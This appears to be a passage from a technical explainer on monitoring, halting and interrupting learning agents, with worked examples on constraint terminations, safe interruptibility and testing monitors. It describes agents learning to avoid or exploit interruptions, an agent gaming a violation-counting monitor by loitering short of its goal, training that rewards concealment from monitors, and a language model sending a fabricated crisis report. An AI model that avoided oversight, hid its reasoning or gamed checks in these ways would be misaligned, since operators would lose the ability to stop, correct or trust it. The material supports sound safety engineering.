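The calculation above treats a halt as a termination, an event in the task after which no more reward is available. But a monitor often stops a run for reasons unrelated to the agent's task, such as a faulty GPU. Such a halt is an interruption, without which the agent would have kept collecting reward.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how to handle the most common interruption, a time limit that developers impose to give the agent varied experience. The learner updates its estimate of a situation's value towards a target:

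- After a termination, the target is r.
- After an interruption, the target is r + g × V(next situation).

The second rule, called bootstrapping, replaces the missing future rewards with the learner's own estimate of them. In the example with a reward of 1, the target after an interruption is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, so the estimate stays at 100 however often the monitor interrupts.

Pardo and colleagues tested this on a small grid with a goal worth 50 points in one corner and a goal worth 20 in another, stopping every episode after three steps. An agent that treated the time limit as a termination always went to the nearest goal, while one that bootstrapped learned to go to the larger one. In a harder test, a simulated one-legged robot trained with bootstrapping in episodes of 200 steps and then hopped for at least a million steps, or two hours. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also found significant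 improvements from bootstrapping at time limits, and noted that developers often overlook this choice or leave it undocumented.

The rule applies to any early stop that the task itself did not cause, such as a false alarm, hardware fault or maintenance. It is the wrong rule when the agent broke a constraint. Suppose the warehouse robot finds a shortcut through a walkway reserved for people, and the monitor stops it at the entrance every time. If the program records each stop as an interruption, the learner values the attempt as if the robot had completed the shortcut. The training data contain no sign of a problem, so the robot keeps trying the walkway, and it could hit someone if the monitor fails to stop it even once.

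The opposite mistake punishes correct behaviour. The monitor with 100 checks described earlier had an alarm precision of 9 per cent, so if a program recorded every halt as a termination, about ten out of eleven would teach the agent to avoid something harmless.

A program needs to record the cause of each halt, and it can keep the penalty for a violation separate from the estimate of future reward. *SafeExplorer* assigns a cost of 1 when an episode ends because the robot has reached an unhealthy state, and no cost when time runs out. Deleting the halted episodes gives the learner a biased picture of what its actions lead to.

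An agent can adapt to halts it can predict. When Pardo and colleagues gave the one-legged robot the time remaining as an input, it learned to throw itself forward just before the limit to gain distance. That is the best policy if nothing after the limit counts, but a real machine that has to keep working after the halt would fall.

### Constraints as Terminations

Because agents with positive rewards learn to avoid terminations, a developer can use terminations to teach constraints. The simplest method ends the agent's reward at any violation. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, short for Constraints as Terminations, replaced the certain ending with a probability that grows with the size of the violation:

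δ = maxᵢ [ pᵢ × min(cᵢ / cᵢ,max , 1) ]

Here cᵢ is the amount by which the agent exceeds limit *i*, or zero if the agent stays within the limit. The scale cᵢ,max is a moving average of the largest recent violation, and pᵢ is the highest termination probability that the designer allows for that constraint. The learner multiplies the current reward and all later rewards by 1 − δ. The simulated robot keeps moving, and only the learner's calculation of reward changes.

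The robot, a small four-legged machine called Solo-12, should keep the torque in each joint below 3 newton-metres. Suppose a joint reaches 3.5, which is 0.5 over the limit, the largest recent violation was 2 over, and pᵢ is 0.25. Then δ is 0.25 × 0.5/2, or about 6 per cent. If the robot exceeded the limit by this much at every step, a reward stream worth 100 would shrink to about 13.

Collisions of the knees or body and hard foot impacts had a pᵢ of 1. For the other constraints, the researchers raised pᵢ from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, so that the robot could explore first and face stricter limits later. There were more than 60 constraint terms in all. In simulation on flat ground, averaged over four training runs, the results were:

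| Method | Total reward | Time above the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Terminate at any violation | 0 | – |
| CaT with every pᵢ set to 1 | 0 | – |
| N-P3O, a method that adds penalties for violations | 593 | 8% |
| CaT | 683 | 0.5% |

The two strict methods learned nothing. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that an untrained robot always violates some constraint, so its reward ended before the robot could learn which movements were better. The comparison with N-P3O is less certain, because Chane-Sane and colleagues reproduced that method themselves and had to alter some constraints to make it work.

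They then ran the trained controller on the real robot, over stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its body. It succeeded in 79 per cent of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time. A version that also expressed the walking task as constraints succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts but exceeded the limit 1.7 per cent of the time. Most of the difference in success came from climbing stairs sideways, where the first version often did not step onto the stairs and succeeded in only 42.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 85 per cent for the second. The value formula predicts this kind of avoidance, though the researchers did not test the cause. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) goes further and builds tasks entirely from constraints.

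Other groups soon adopted the method for robots that walk and handle objects, including *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) and *Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The method requires changing only a few lines of an existing program. Later work has shown more clearly where it fails.

Under the formula, a large enough reward makes a violation worthwhile for the agent unless δ is 1. For an agent that earns 1 point per step and has a value of 100, a violation with δ at 1 per cent is worthwhile if it earns more than about 2 points on that step. With δ at 25 per cent, it has to earn about 34. δ also depends only on the worst violation, so, as *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) points out, an agent that breaks several constraints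 at once is penalised no more than for the worst of them.

Milosevic and colleagues instead use a survival probability that falls exponentially with the sum of the violations, so every violation lowers it. They also prove that a fixed survival probability does not limit the total amount of violation. Once the probability is close to zero, further violations barely reduce it. Such methods train an agent to avoid violations but, unlike a shield, do not block unsafe actions when the agent is in use.

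A more visible failure occurs when the goal lies close to a constraint. In *SCoCaT*, Arora, Marsal I Castan and colleagues (2026) trained simulated spacecraft to dock under a speed limit that applied within half a metre of the target. Waiting just outside the docking position earned nearly full reward with no risk of termination, while entering it carried some risk at every step. If that risk is 30 per cent per step, waiting is better if it earns more than 2.3 per cent of the reward for docking.

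On a simulated floating platform, the agent trained with CaT learned to wait. It complied with its constraints 99.4 per cent of the time, but it spent at least a tenth of its time in the docking position in only 0.4 per cent of episodes. It would have scored almost perfectly on a monitor that counted violations. Arora and colleagues added a second value estimate that tracks success and ignores the terminations. With it, the agent spent at least a tenth of its time in position in every episode, and compliance fell only to 98.8 per cent. Adding the success signal to the ordinary reward as a bonus did not work, because it weakened the constraints.

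On a simulated small satellite, which is harder to control, the corrected method docked successfully in 61 per cent of episodes and the original in none. An agent with no constraints docked in 93 per cent, but it broke the docking speed limit 12 times as often as the corrected method. One of the five training runs with the correction never reached the target. On the physical platform, the corrected method succeeded in three of four attempts and CaT in none, but there were too few attempts to be conclusive.

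### Safe interruptibility

Sometimes operators want to be able to stop an agent repeatedly without teaching it to avoid or seek being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. This gives the robot a reason to stay indoors, although the task has not changed and carrying boxes in is still the more important job.

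Their solution is to make an interruption a temporary change to the agent's behaviour instead of an event in its environment. An interruption scheme has three parts:

- a function *I* that gives the probability of an interruption in the current situation, for instance 1 when someone has pressed a button
- an interruption policy, the behaviour that takes over, such as stopping all movement
- a cap θ on the probability that the interruption takes effect

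The agent follows the interruption policy with probability θ × *I* and its own policy the rest of the time. Its own policy is safely interruptible if, for every choice of *I* and interruption policy, some sequence of caps θ rising towards 1 still lets the agent's policy become optimal for the task *without* interruptions. The agent then ends up acting as if nobody will ever interrupt it again.

Whether an agent meets this definition depends on its update rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two classic methods that keep a table of values Q(s, a) for taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, they move the entry towards a target:

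Q-learning: r + g × max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + g × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action taken next

Suppose the reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and in the next situation the best action has a value of 10 and the emergency stop a value of 2. If an operator forces the stop, the Q-learning target is still 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, because Q-learning uses the value of the best available action. The Sarsa target is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. If operators intervene half the time, Sarsa's estimate settles around 6.4, and the agent starts to avoid situations where they intervene.

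In an example from Orseau and Armstrong's proof, an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 can stay where it is for a reward of 0.9 per step or alternate between two places for 1 per step. Alternating has a value of 2 and staying 1.8. If operators interrupt the agent at least half the time in the second place, alternating is worth at most 1.75, so an agent that includes the interruptions in its value estimates stays put permanently. Safe Sarsa, a modified version of Sarsa, computes its learning target with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the operator forced, and it is safely interruptible.

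The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa depend on several assumptions. The task has a finite number of situations, and the agent can get from any one to any other. Rewards are bounded, and the learning rate shrinks neither too fast nor too slowly. The agent tries every action in every situation infinitely often, while its choices gradually become less random. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the reward function is correct.

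The agent has to keep exploring, and interruptions that always succeed could keep it from ever learning about some situations, so some interruptions have to fail. One permitted schedule sets the probability that an interruption succeeds at step *t* to θ = 1 − 1/ln *t*. After a million steps, about 7 per cent of attempts to interrupt the agent would still have no effect. Replacing the 1 in the numerator with a smaller constant reduces that share, but few operators would accept an emergency stop that is designed to fail some of the time.

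Q-learning's protection also depends on how the program records a halt. It covers interruptions that replace the agent's action while the task continues. If the program records the halt as a termination, the target shrinks to the reward *r*, and Q-learning has the same bias as any other method. Time limits biased the Q-learning agent in Pardo and colleagues' grid in this way.

Orseau and Armstrong extended a weaker form of the result to an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment. They left open whether methods that adjust a policy directly can have the property. PPO and GRPO are such methods, so the proof doesn't cover them. An agent that acts as if interruptions will never recur also learns nothing from the ones its behaviour warranted, which is the same problem as with the walkway.

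### No experience of recovery

A halt ends the agent's experience when something goes wrong. If the monitor halts a walking robot whenever it tilts more than 20 degrees, the training data contain no example of what to do at 25 degrees. If someone bumps into the robot after training, or the monitor misses a fall, the robot enters a state it never trained on. Its value estimates there are guesses, which also makes bootstrapping from a halted state less reliable. A shield that replaces every unsafe action leaves a similar gap in the training data.

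Chane-Sane and colleagues give learning to recover from violations as one reason for using termination probabilities below 1. Their simulated robot keeps moving after a violation and can still earn part of its reward, so it can learn which movements bring it back within the limits. Milosevic and colleagues call this virtual termination and distinguish it from a halt that ends the episode completely. Virtual termination is safe in a simulator, but a real robot that keeps moving after a violation may break something.

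Developers can also start some episodes in situations the agent would otherwise rarely reach. In *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated spacecraft to approach a tumbling piece of debris, grip it and stop its rotation. They gradually lengthened the approach but still started some episodes close to the target, so the agent kept practising the grip while it learned to approach.

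### Thresholds that go stale

A threshold that fits an untrained agent may not fit the same agent later. Suppose the warehouse robot drops 10 per cent of its boxes at first, and its developers set an alarm at 15 per cent. After training, it drops 1 per cent. If a worn gripper then raises that to 8 per cent, the robot is dropping boxes at eight times its trained rate, but the alarm doesn't go off. Early training is also noisier, and AEGIS issued three of its false warnings in that phase. A tolerance loose enough to prevent them could be too loose afterwards.

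Other limits become too strict as the agent improves. Pardo and colleagues noticed that simulated walkers reached the time limit more often as they got better at staying upright. Agents that treated those stops as terminations received inconsistent values for similar situations, and their progress often levelled off. Stored experience also goes out of date as the agent changes, because the halts in old records reflect how an earlier version behaved.

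CaT addresses part of this by updating its scale after every batch. If the largest recent violation falls from 2 newton-metres to 0.5, the termination probability for an excess of 0.5 rises from 6 to 25 per cent. The limit itself stays at 3 newton-metres. But if the agent slowly gets worse, the scale grows with its violations, and an excess of the same size becomes less likely to cause a termination.

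Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues found a version of this problem within a single task. Their spacecraft had to keep its speed below 0.01 metres per second while gripping the debris, but it approached at about 0.1. This exceeded the limit by about 0.09, and the termination probability for later violations was scaled against that figure. A dangerous drift of 0.01 above the limit during the grip then had a termination probability of only 0.25 × 0.01/0.09, or about 3 per cent.

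They split the constraint into a loose speed limit that always applied and a strict one that applied only during contact, each with its own scale. The same drift then had a termination probability of about 50 per cent. Doubling the maximum probability accounts for a factor of two in this eighteenfold increase, and the separate scale accounts for the remaining factor of nine. The complete system succeeded in 99.5 per cent of 1,000 simulated trials, while a version with a single constraint failed as they had predicted. A monitor for any agent whose work has distinct stages could also use separate thresholds.

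### Training against the monitor

Training an agent against a monitor can turn visible failures into silent ones, because it reinforces whatever keeps the checks from firing, including better concealment. For this reason, OpenAI's practice as of September 2026 is to keep a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), from the automated graders that score its work during training, so that the reasoning remains useful for detecting misbehaviour. This separation needs continuous checking. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that graders had access to the reasoning in some of the training of recent OpenAI models.

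## Testing whether the monitors work

A check that has stopped working raises no alarms, just like a working check on a healthy agent. If a software update disconnects the shop's refund gate from the payment tool, the operators see a log with no alarms, as they would in a month without mistakes.

Waiting for an alarm rarely shows whether a monitor works, because failures are rare. Suppose a fault occurs on 1 per cent of days, and a working monitor catches 90 per cent of faults and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of the other days. The working monitor has a 74 per cent chance of staying silent for 30 days, while a dead one is certain to stay silent. If the operators initially put the chance that the monitor was dead at 5 per cent, 30 silent days should raise their estimate to only 6.6 per cent.

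Causing a fault deliberately gives much stronger evidence. If the check misses a deliberate fault that it should catch, the probability that it is dead rises from 5 to 34 per cent, and if it also misses a second, unrelated fault, to 84 per cent.

### A test procedure

For the refund gate, a full test has five steps:

1. Run the gate on healthy data and count the false alarms. The shop replays 3,000 past refunds that its staff have confirmed as correct. If the gate refuses six, its false-alarm rate is 0.2 per cent.
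2. Inject each fault that the gate should catch. The testers request a refund on another customer's order, on an item that the warehouse hasn't received, to the wrong card, and for 50.01 dollars when only 50 remain. They also request exactly 50 dollars on a valid return, which the gate should allow.
3. Replay past incidents, such as the timeout that led the agent to refund the same lamp twice.
4. Hold out a whole kind of failure. The developers write the rules and set the thresholds without using any timeouts, for example, and then test the gate on timeouts.
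5. Confirm from an independent signal that the gate ran. If the payment service's log shows 412 refunds and the gate recorded 390 decisions, 22 refunds bypassed it.

An injected fault should enter the system where a real one would, because a test that calls the gate's code directly will pass even if the harness no longer uses the gate. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes small programs that sit between an agent and its tools, its language model, its safety checks and other agents. For each fault, the tester chooses at which of these points to inject it, which call triggers it and what to change. The faults include a reply delayed by about 15 seconds, a task sent to the wrong agent and a loop that repeats the same tool call. Each has an expected signal in the agent's records, so the tester can tell whether a check missed the fault or the injection failed. *AgentCheck* (2026) alters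 the replies from an agent's tools and records each run for comparison. The size of the fault also matters, so Lei and colleagues tested AEGIS with errors scaled to ordinary rounding differences.

A monitor that always fires will catch every injected fault, so *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) pairs each faulty run with a clean version of the same run. Its test set has 637 such pairs. The score is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, so a monitor that always fires or never fires scores zero. *ReAP* (2026), which tests monitors for robots, also measures how early the first alarm comes, since an alarm after the robot has dropped a glass counts as a detection but comes too late to prevent the damage.

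*Progress Probes P²* (2026) trained its monitor on three of six robot tasks, tested it on the other three, and repeated this for all 20 possible splits. The same design works with six kinds of failure in place of the six tasks. Testing only on familiar failures can be misleading. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, monitors tuned on injected failures ranked natural ones no better than chance.

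A test of a monitor should continue until the alert reaches someone who can act on it. Wu describes a nine-hour outage in which three alarms failed. A quiet-hours filter blocked both alert channels, another program logged a warning without sending it, and a restart script reported success without checking whether the system worked.

A missed failure matters most when someone could have repaired it. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) tested how often this happens with coding agents that had written programs, many with checks. After a change in conditions made the programs fail, the researchers called the agents on every failure, whether or not a check had fired, without telling them what had changed. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, repaired 161 of the 169 failures on which its programs had raised no alarm. This repair rate is somewhat inflated because the researchers left out changes under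 which none of the original programs could complete the task.

### How many injected faults are enough

If a check catches a fraction *D* of faults, the probability that it catches *n* independent faults in a row is *D*ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that *D* is at least 95 per cent, the testers need a result that a worse check would produce less than 5 per cent of the time:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

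With 58 faults the left side is 5.1 per cent, and with 59 it is 4.8 per cent. The check therefore has to catch 59 injected faults without a miss. A test that allows misses needs more faults:

| Detection rate to show, with 95% confidence | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The testers have to choose the column in advance. If they start with 59 faults and extend the test to 93 after the check misses one, they give a poor check a second chance to pass, and the confidence falls below 95 per cent.

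Small tests support only weak claims, since a check that catches ten out of ten faults could still have a true detection rate as low as 74 per cent. Testing each check with 59 faults would take 5,900 injections for a monitor with 100 checks. One or two faults per check are enough to find most of the checks that don't work at all, so operators can run this shorter test after every update and keep the 59-fault test for the most important checks.

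The calculation applies only to faults like those injected. Injecting the same wrong price 59 times tests only one fault. If the injected faults represent 60 per cent of the failures that occur in practice, and the testers know nothing about the rest, a 95 per cent detection rate guarantees only that the check catches at least 57 per cent of all failures.

### An agent with 67 empty checks

Wu studied a personal assistant that had run continuously since March 2026. It used about 40 scheduled jobs to collect material, maintain notes and send summaries to its owner through messaging apps. By June the system had 827 checks and 4,286 unit tests, which test small pieces of code. Over eight weeks from April to early June, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the live system was failing while every automated indicator looked normal. The failures went unflagged for between 13 hours and 60 days.

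The program that ran the checks looked for each check's code in a particular field of a configuration file. For 67 checks, about one in 12 of the final total, the code was in a field with a different name. The program ran empty code for these checks, and because empty code raises no error, it recorded a pass every time for months.

Wu required anyone adding a check to break the condition deliberately and confirm that the check fired. In one such test, a new check did not fire, which led to the discovery of the 67. These tests also exposed checks that searched the code for a phrase and matched their own text.

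Counting the items each check examined might have revealed the empty checks. A heartbeat alone would not have, because the program that ran the checks was working. Wu's system still needed heartbeats for other faults. A monitoring script crashed and stayed off for seven days because nothing monitored it. The script now updates a file at intervals, and a separate job can check the file's age.

In several other incidents, the tests or diagnostic tools themselves failed. One summary counted checks that had failed but ignored checks that had crashed, so it reported that everything was in order. In the 60-day incident, the Mac's security settings stopped backups to an external drive. They also blocked the tools Wu used to investigate, which returned empty results that looked normal. The tools now record denied access separately from an empty result.

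In another incident, a malformed character caused a request to fail, and the system gave a language model the error messages instead of the notes it was meant to summarise. The model wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened, and the system sent it to the owner while all the tests were passing.

People reading the output found roughly 70 per cent of the silent failures. They noticed, for instance, that a summary seemed shallow or hadn't arrived. Wu now sets aside 30 minutes a week to read the output as an ordinary user would, with no programming allowed.

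Partway through the study, Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents. The checks in place at the time of each incident would not have fully prevented any of them, and would have given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem. Wu judged that, in 13 of the 15 cases, the checks added afterwards would be at least half effective against a recurrence.

Wu also injected 16 faults, ten that repeated known incidents and six that tested suspected blind spots. The system eventually caught all 16, but only after Wu added checks in response to the first results. The final score therefore doesn't measure how well the system would catch a new fault.

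Wu's choice of cases largely explains the finding that the checks prevented none of the 15 incidents. The study included an incident only if the automated indicators had stayed normal, so it left out any problem that a check caught early. Estimating the share of problems the checks prevent would require counting those problems too. The same selection raises the share found by people, and it leaves out failures that were still silent when the study ended.

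The study also covers a single system with an unusually attentive owner, who designed it, ran it and wrote the paper. Wu and Claude classified the incidents without independent coders. Claude had also helped build the system, and it drafted the manuscript under Wu's supervision. The incident reports and code are public, so others can examine the classifications. These limits affect the finding of 67 empty checks least, because the checks were a plain programming error that could be found however the incidents were classified.

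### Detectors that rely on run length

A monitor can also pass a test for the wrong reason. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) examined how much of the reported performance comes from cues such as the length of a run. The study used Llama-3.1-8B, a small and now old model, as a customer-service agent for an airline and a shop. The agent completed 64 of 660 tasks.

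Each monitor was scored on how well it ranked failed runs above successful ones, where random guessing scores 0.5. For two of the monitors, the part of the score that transcript length could predict was then removed.

| What the monitor uses | Score | Score after removing the effect of length |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | 0.716 | – |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 | – |
| Similarity of the text to successful runs | 0.551 | 0.543 |
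| A language model's judgement of the transcript | 0.433 | – |
| The agent's internal activations | 0.787 | 0.679 |

Counting steps worked better than either monitor that read the text, because failing runs tended to be longer. But transcript length scored 0.740 on the airline tasks and only 0.456 on the retail tasks, where failing runs were slightly shorter. A monitor that had learned to flag long transcripts would therefore look good on the airline tasks and do worse than guessing on the retail tasks.

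The most successful monitor read the agent's activations, the numbers inside the network, just before each step. It compared them with their average over successful runs:

z = ‖(h − μ) / σ‖ / √d

Here *h* is the list of *d* activations, and μ and σ are their means and standard deviations in successful runs. The run's score is its highest *z*, which comes from the step that looks least like a successful run. After the correction for length, this monitor kept about three-fifths of its advantage over guessing. On failures where no tool had returned an error, it scored 0.624 (confidence interval 0.523 to 0.720).

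The results of these tests can also depend on which language model plays the customers. When Naagarajan and Streif replaced GPT-4o in that role with a smaller open model, the text-similarity monitor's score fell from 0.805 to 0.547, while the activation monitor's score stayed at about 0.8.

Some monitors also identify the step where a run went wrong, which helps the person who answers the alarm. A rule that always picks the last step, whatever happened in the run, was right in 67, 88 and 96 per cent of failures on three sets of tasks. The activation monitor was right in 31, 53 and 12 per cent. The rule did well because most of the agents had given up, and such runs, which have no single fatal step, are labelled by convention at the point where the agent stopped trying. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failures and found a step that made success impossible in only 66. On a set of 38 failures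 with a confirmed fatal step, the best rule based on position was right 44.2 per cent of the time, close to the 42.5 per cent expected from random guesses.

Their correction has four steps:

1. Score rules that always name the first, middle or last step, along with a random guess.
2. Choose the best position rule on half of the runs and measure its accuracy on the other half, repeating this over many random splits.
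3. Subtract that accuracy from the accuracy of the method under test, and test whether the difference could be due to chance.
4. If several methods are under test, adjust for the number of comparisons.

On Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by groups of agents, six of ten published results still beat the best position rule. The strongest named the right step in 51.6 per cent of cases on one part of the benchmark. Always naming the first step would have been right in 15.9 per cent of those cases, and always naming the second in 26.0 per cent, so the size of the advantage depends on which simple rules the tester tries. Naagarajan and Streif tested 30 combinations of method and benchmark themselves. Six passed the correction, all of which involved finding errors in written mathematics rather than in agents' runs.

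A combination of the monitors' signals caught 63 per cent of failures with a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. At that rate, only a quarter of its alarms would be real if 5 per cent of runs failed, and 6 per cent if 1 per cent did. The paper recommends using such a monitor to decide which runs people review first. The evidence comes from a few tasks and mostly small models, and the activation monitor works only where operators can read the model's internal state.

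### Scoring perception monitors by outcomes

A monitor's score also depends on whether the tester counts errors or their consequences. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, studied this for perception models, which turn camera images into information such as the position of a pedestrian. They proposed three measures:

- Safety gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it
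- Residual hazard = safety with a perfect model − safety with the monitor
- Availability cost = progress on the task without the monitor − progress with it

In the simplest case, the tester scores each image separately. The three measures are then the shares of all images that result in correct alarms, misses and false alarms.

Guerin and colleagues tested a simulated car that brakes when its perception model detects a pedestrian ahead. In each of 53 runs, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars while smoke, rain, sun glare or a camera fault disturbed the images. A monitor stopped the car if image contrast was too low or if detected objects appeared and disappeared implausibly.

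| How the test scored the monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| By errors in each image | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| By accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught three-quarters of the errors on individual images and rejected few good images. Over whole runs, however, it prevented only half of the accidents and cut driving time by 80 per cent. Driving time fell mainly because a single alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. Each run had 220 images, so even a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per image would leave only 11 per cent of runs uninterrupted if false alarms were independent. A real car could drive on after a false alarm, so it would lose less time. The accident result is uncertain because only about eight runs would have ended in an accident without the monitor.

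In a test of emergency drone landings, false alarms made the system less safe as well as less useful. Rejecting a good landing site sometimes left the drone with only worse ones. Safety gain was 0.805 when the researchers scored each proposed site, but 0.108 when they scored the site where the drone would have landed.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) applied the three measures to a model that locates the runway in images of a landing. The model was wrong on 20.2 per cent of 2,212 images. The paper combined three monitors, which checked the aircraft's position and angle, the general appearance of the image, and the model's activations. Together they reduced uncaught errors to 10.5 per cent of images, but raised false alarms on 31.1 per cent of all images, or about 39 per cent of those the model had got right.

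The three monitors together rejected 40.8 per cent of all images. Rejecting the same share at random would have reduced uncaught errors to 12.0 per cent, almost as low as with the monitors. The activation monitor did better on its own, catching nearly twice as many errors as random rejection at the same rate. The position monitor has another purpose, to keep the aircraft within the conditions the model was designed for, so this comparison doesn't capture all of its value.

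Dario and colleagues then added blur, fog, noise and other disturbances to the images, each at three strengths. The results show why a test needs both weak faults and a count of false alarms. The appearance monitor caught 30 per cent of the errors under the weakest defocus blur and all of them at the next strength. It also caught every error under the weakest noise, but only by rejecting 99.8 per cent of the images, including nearly all those the model had got right.
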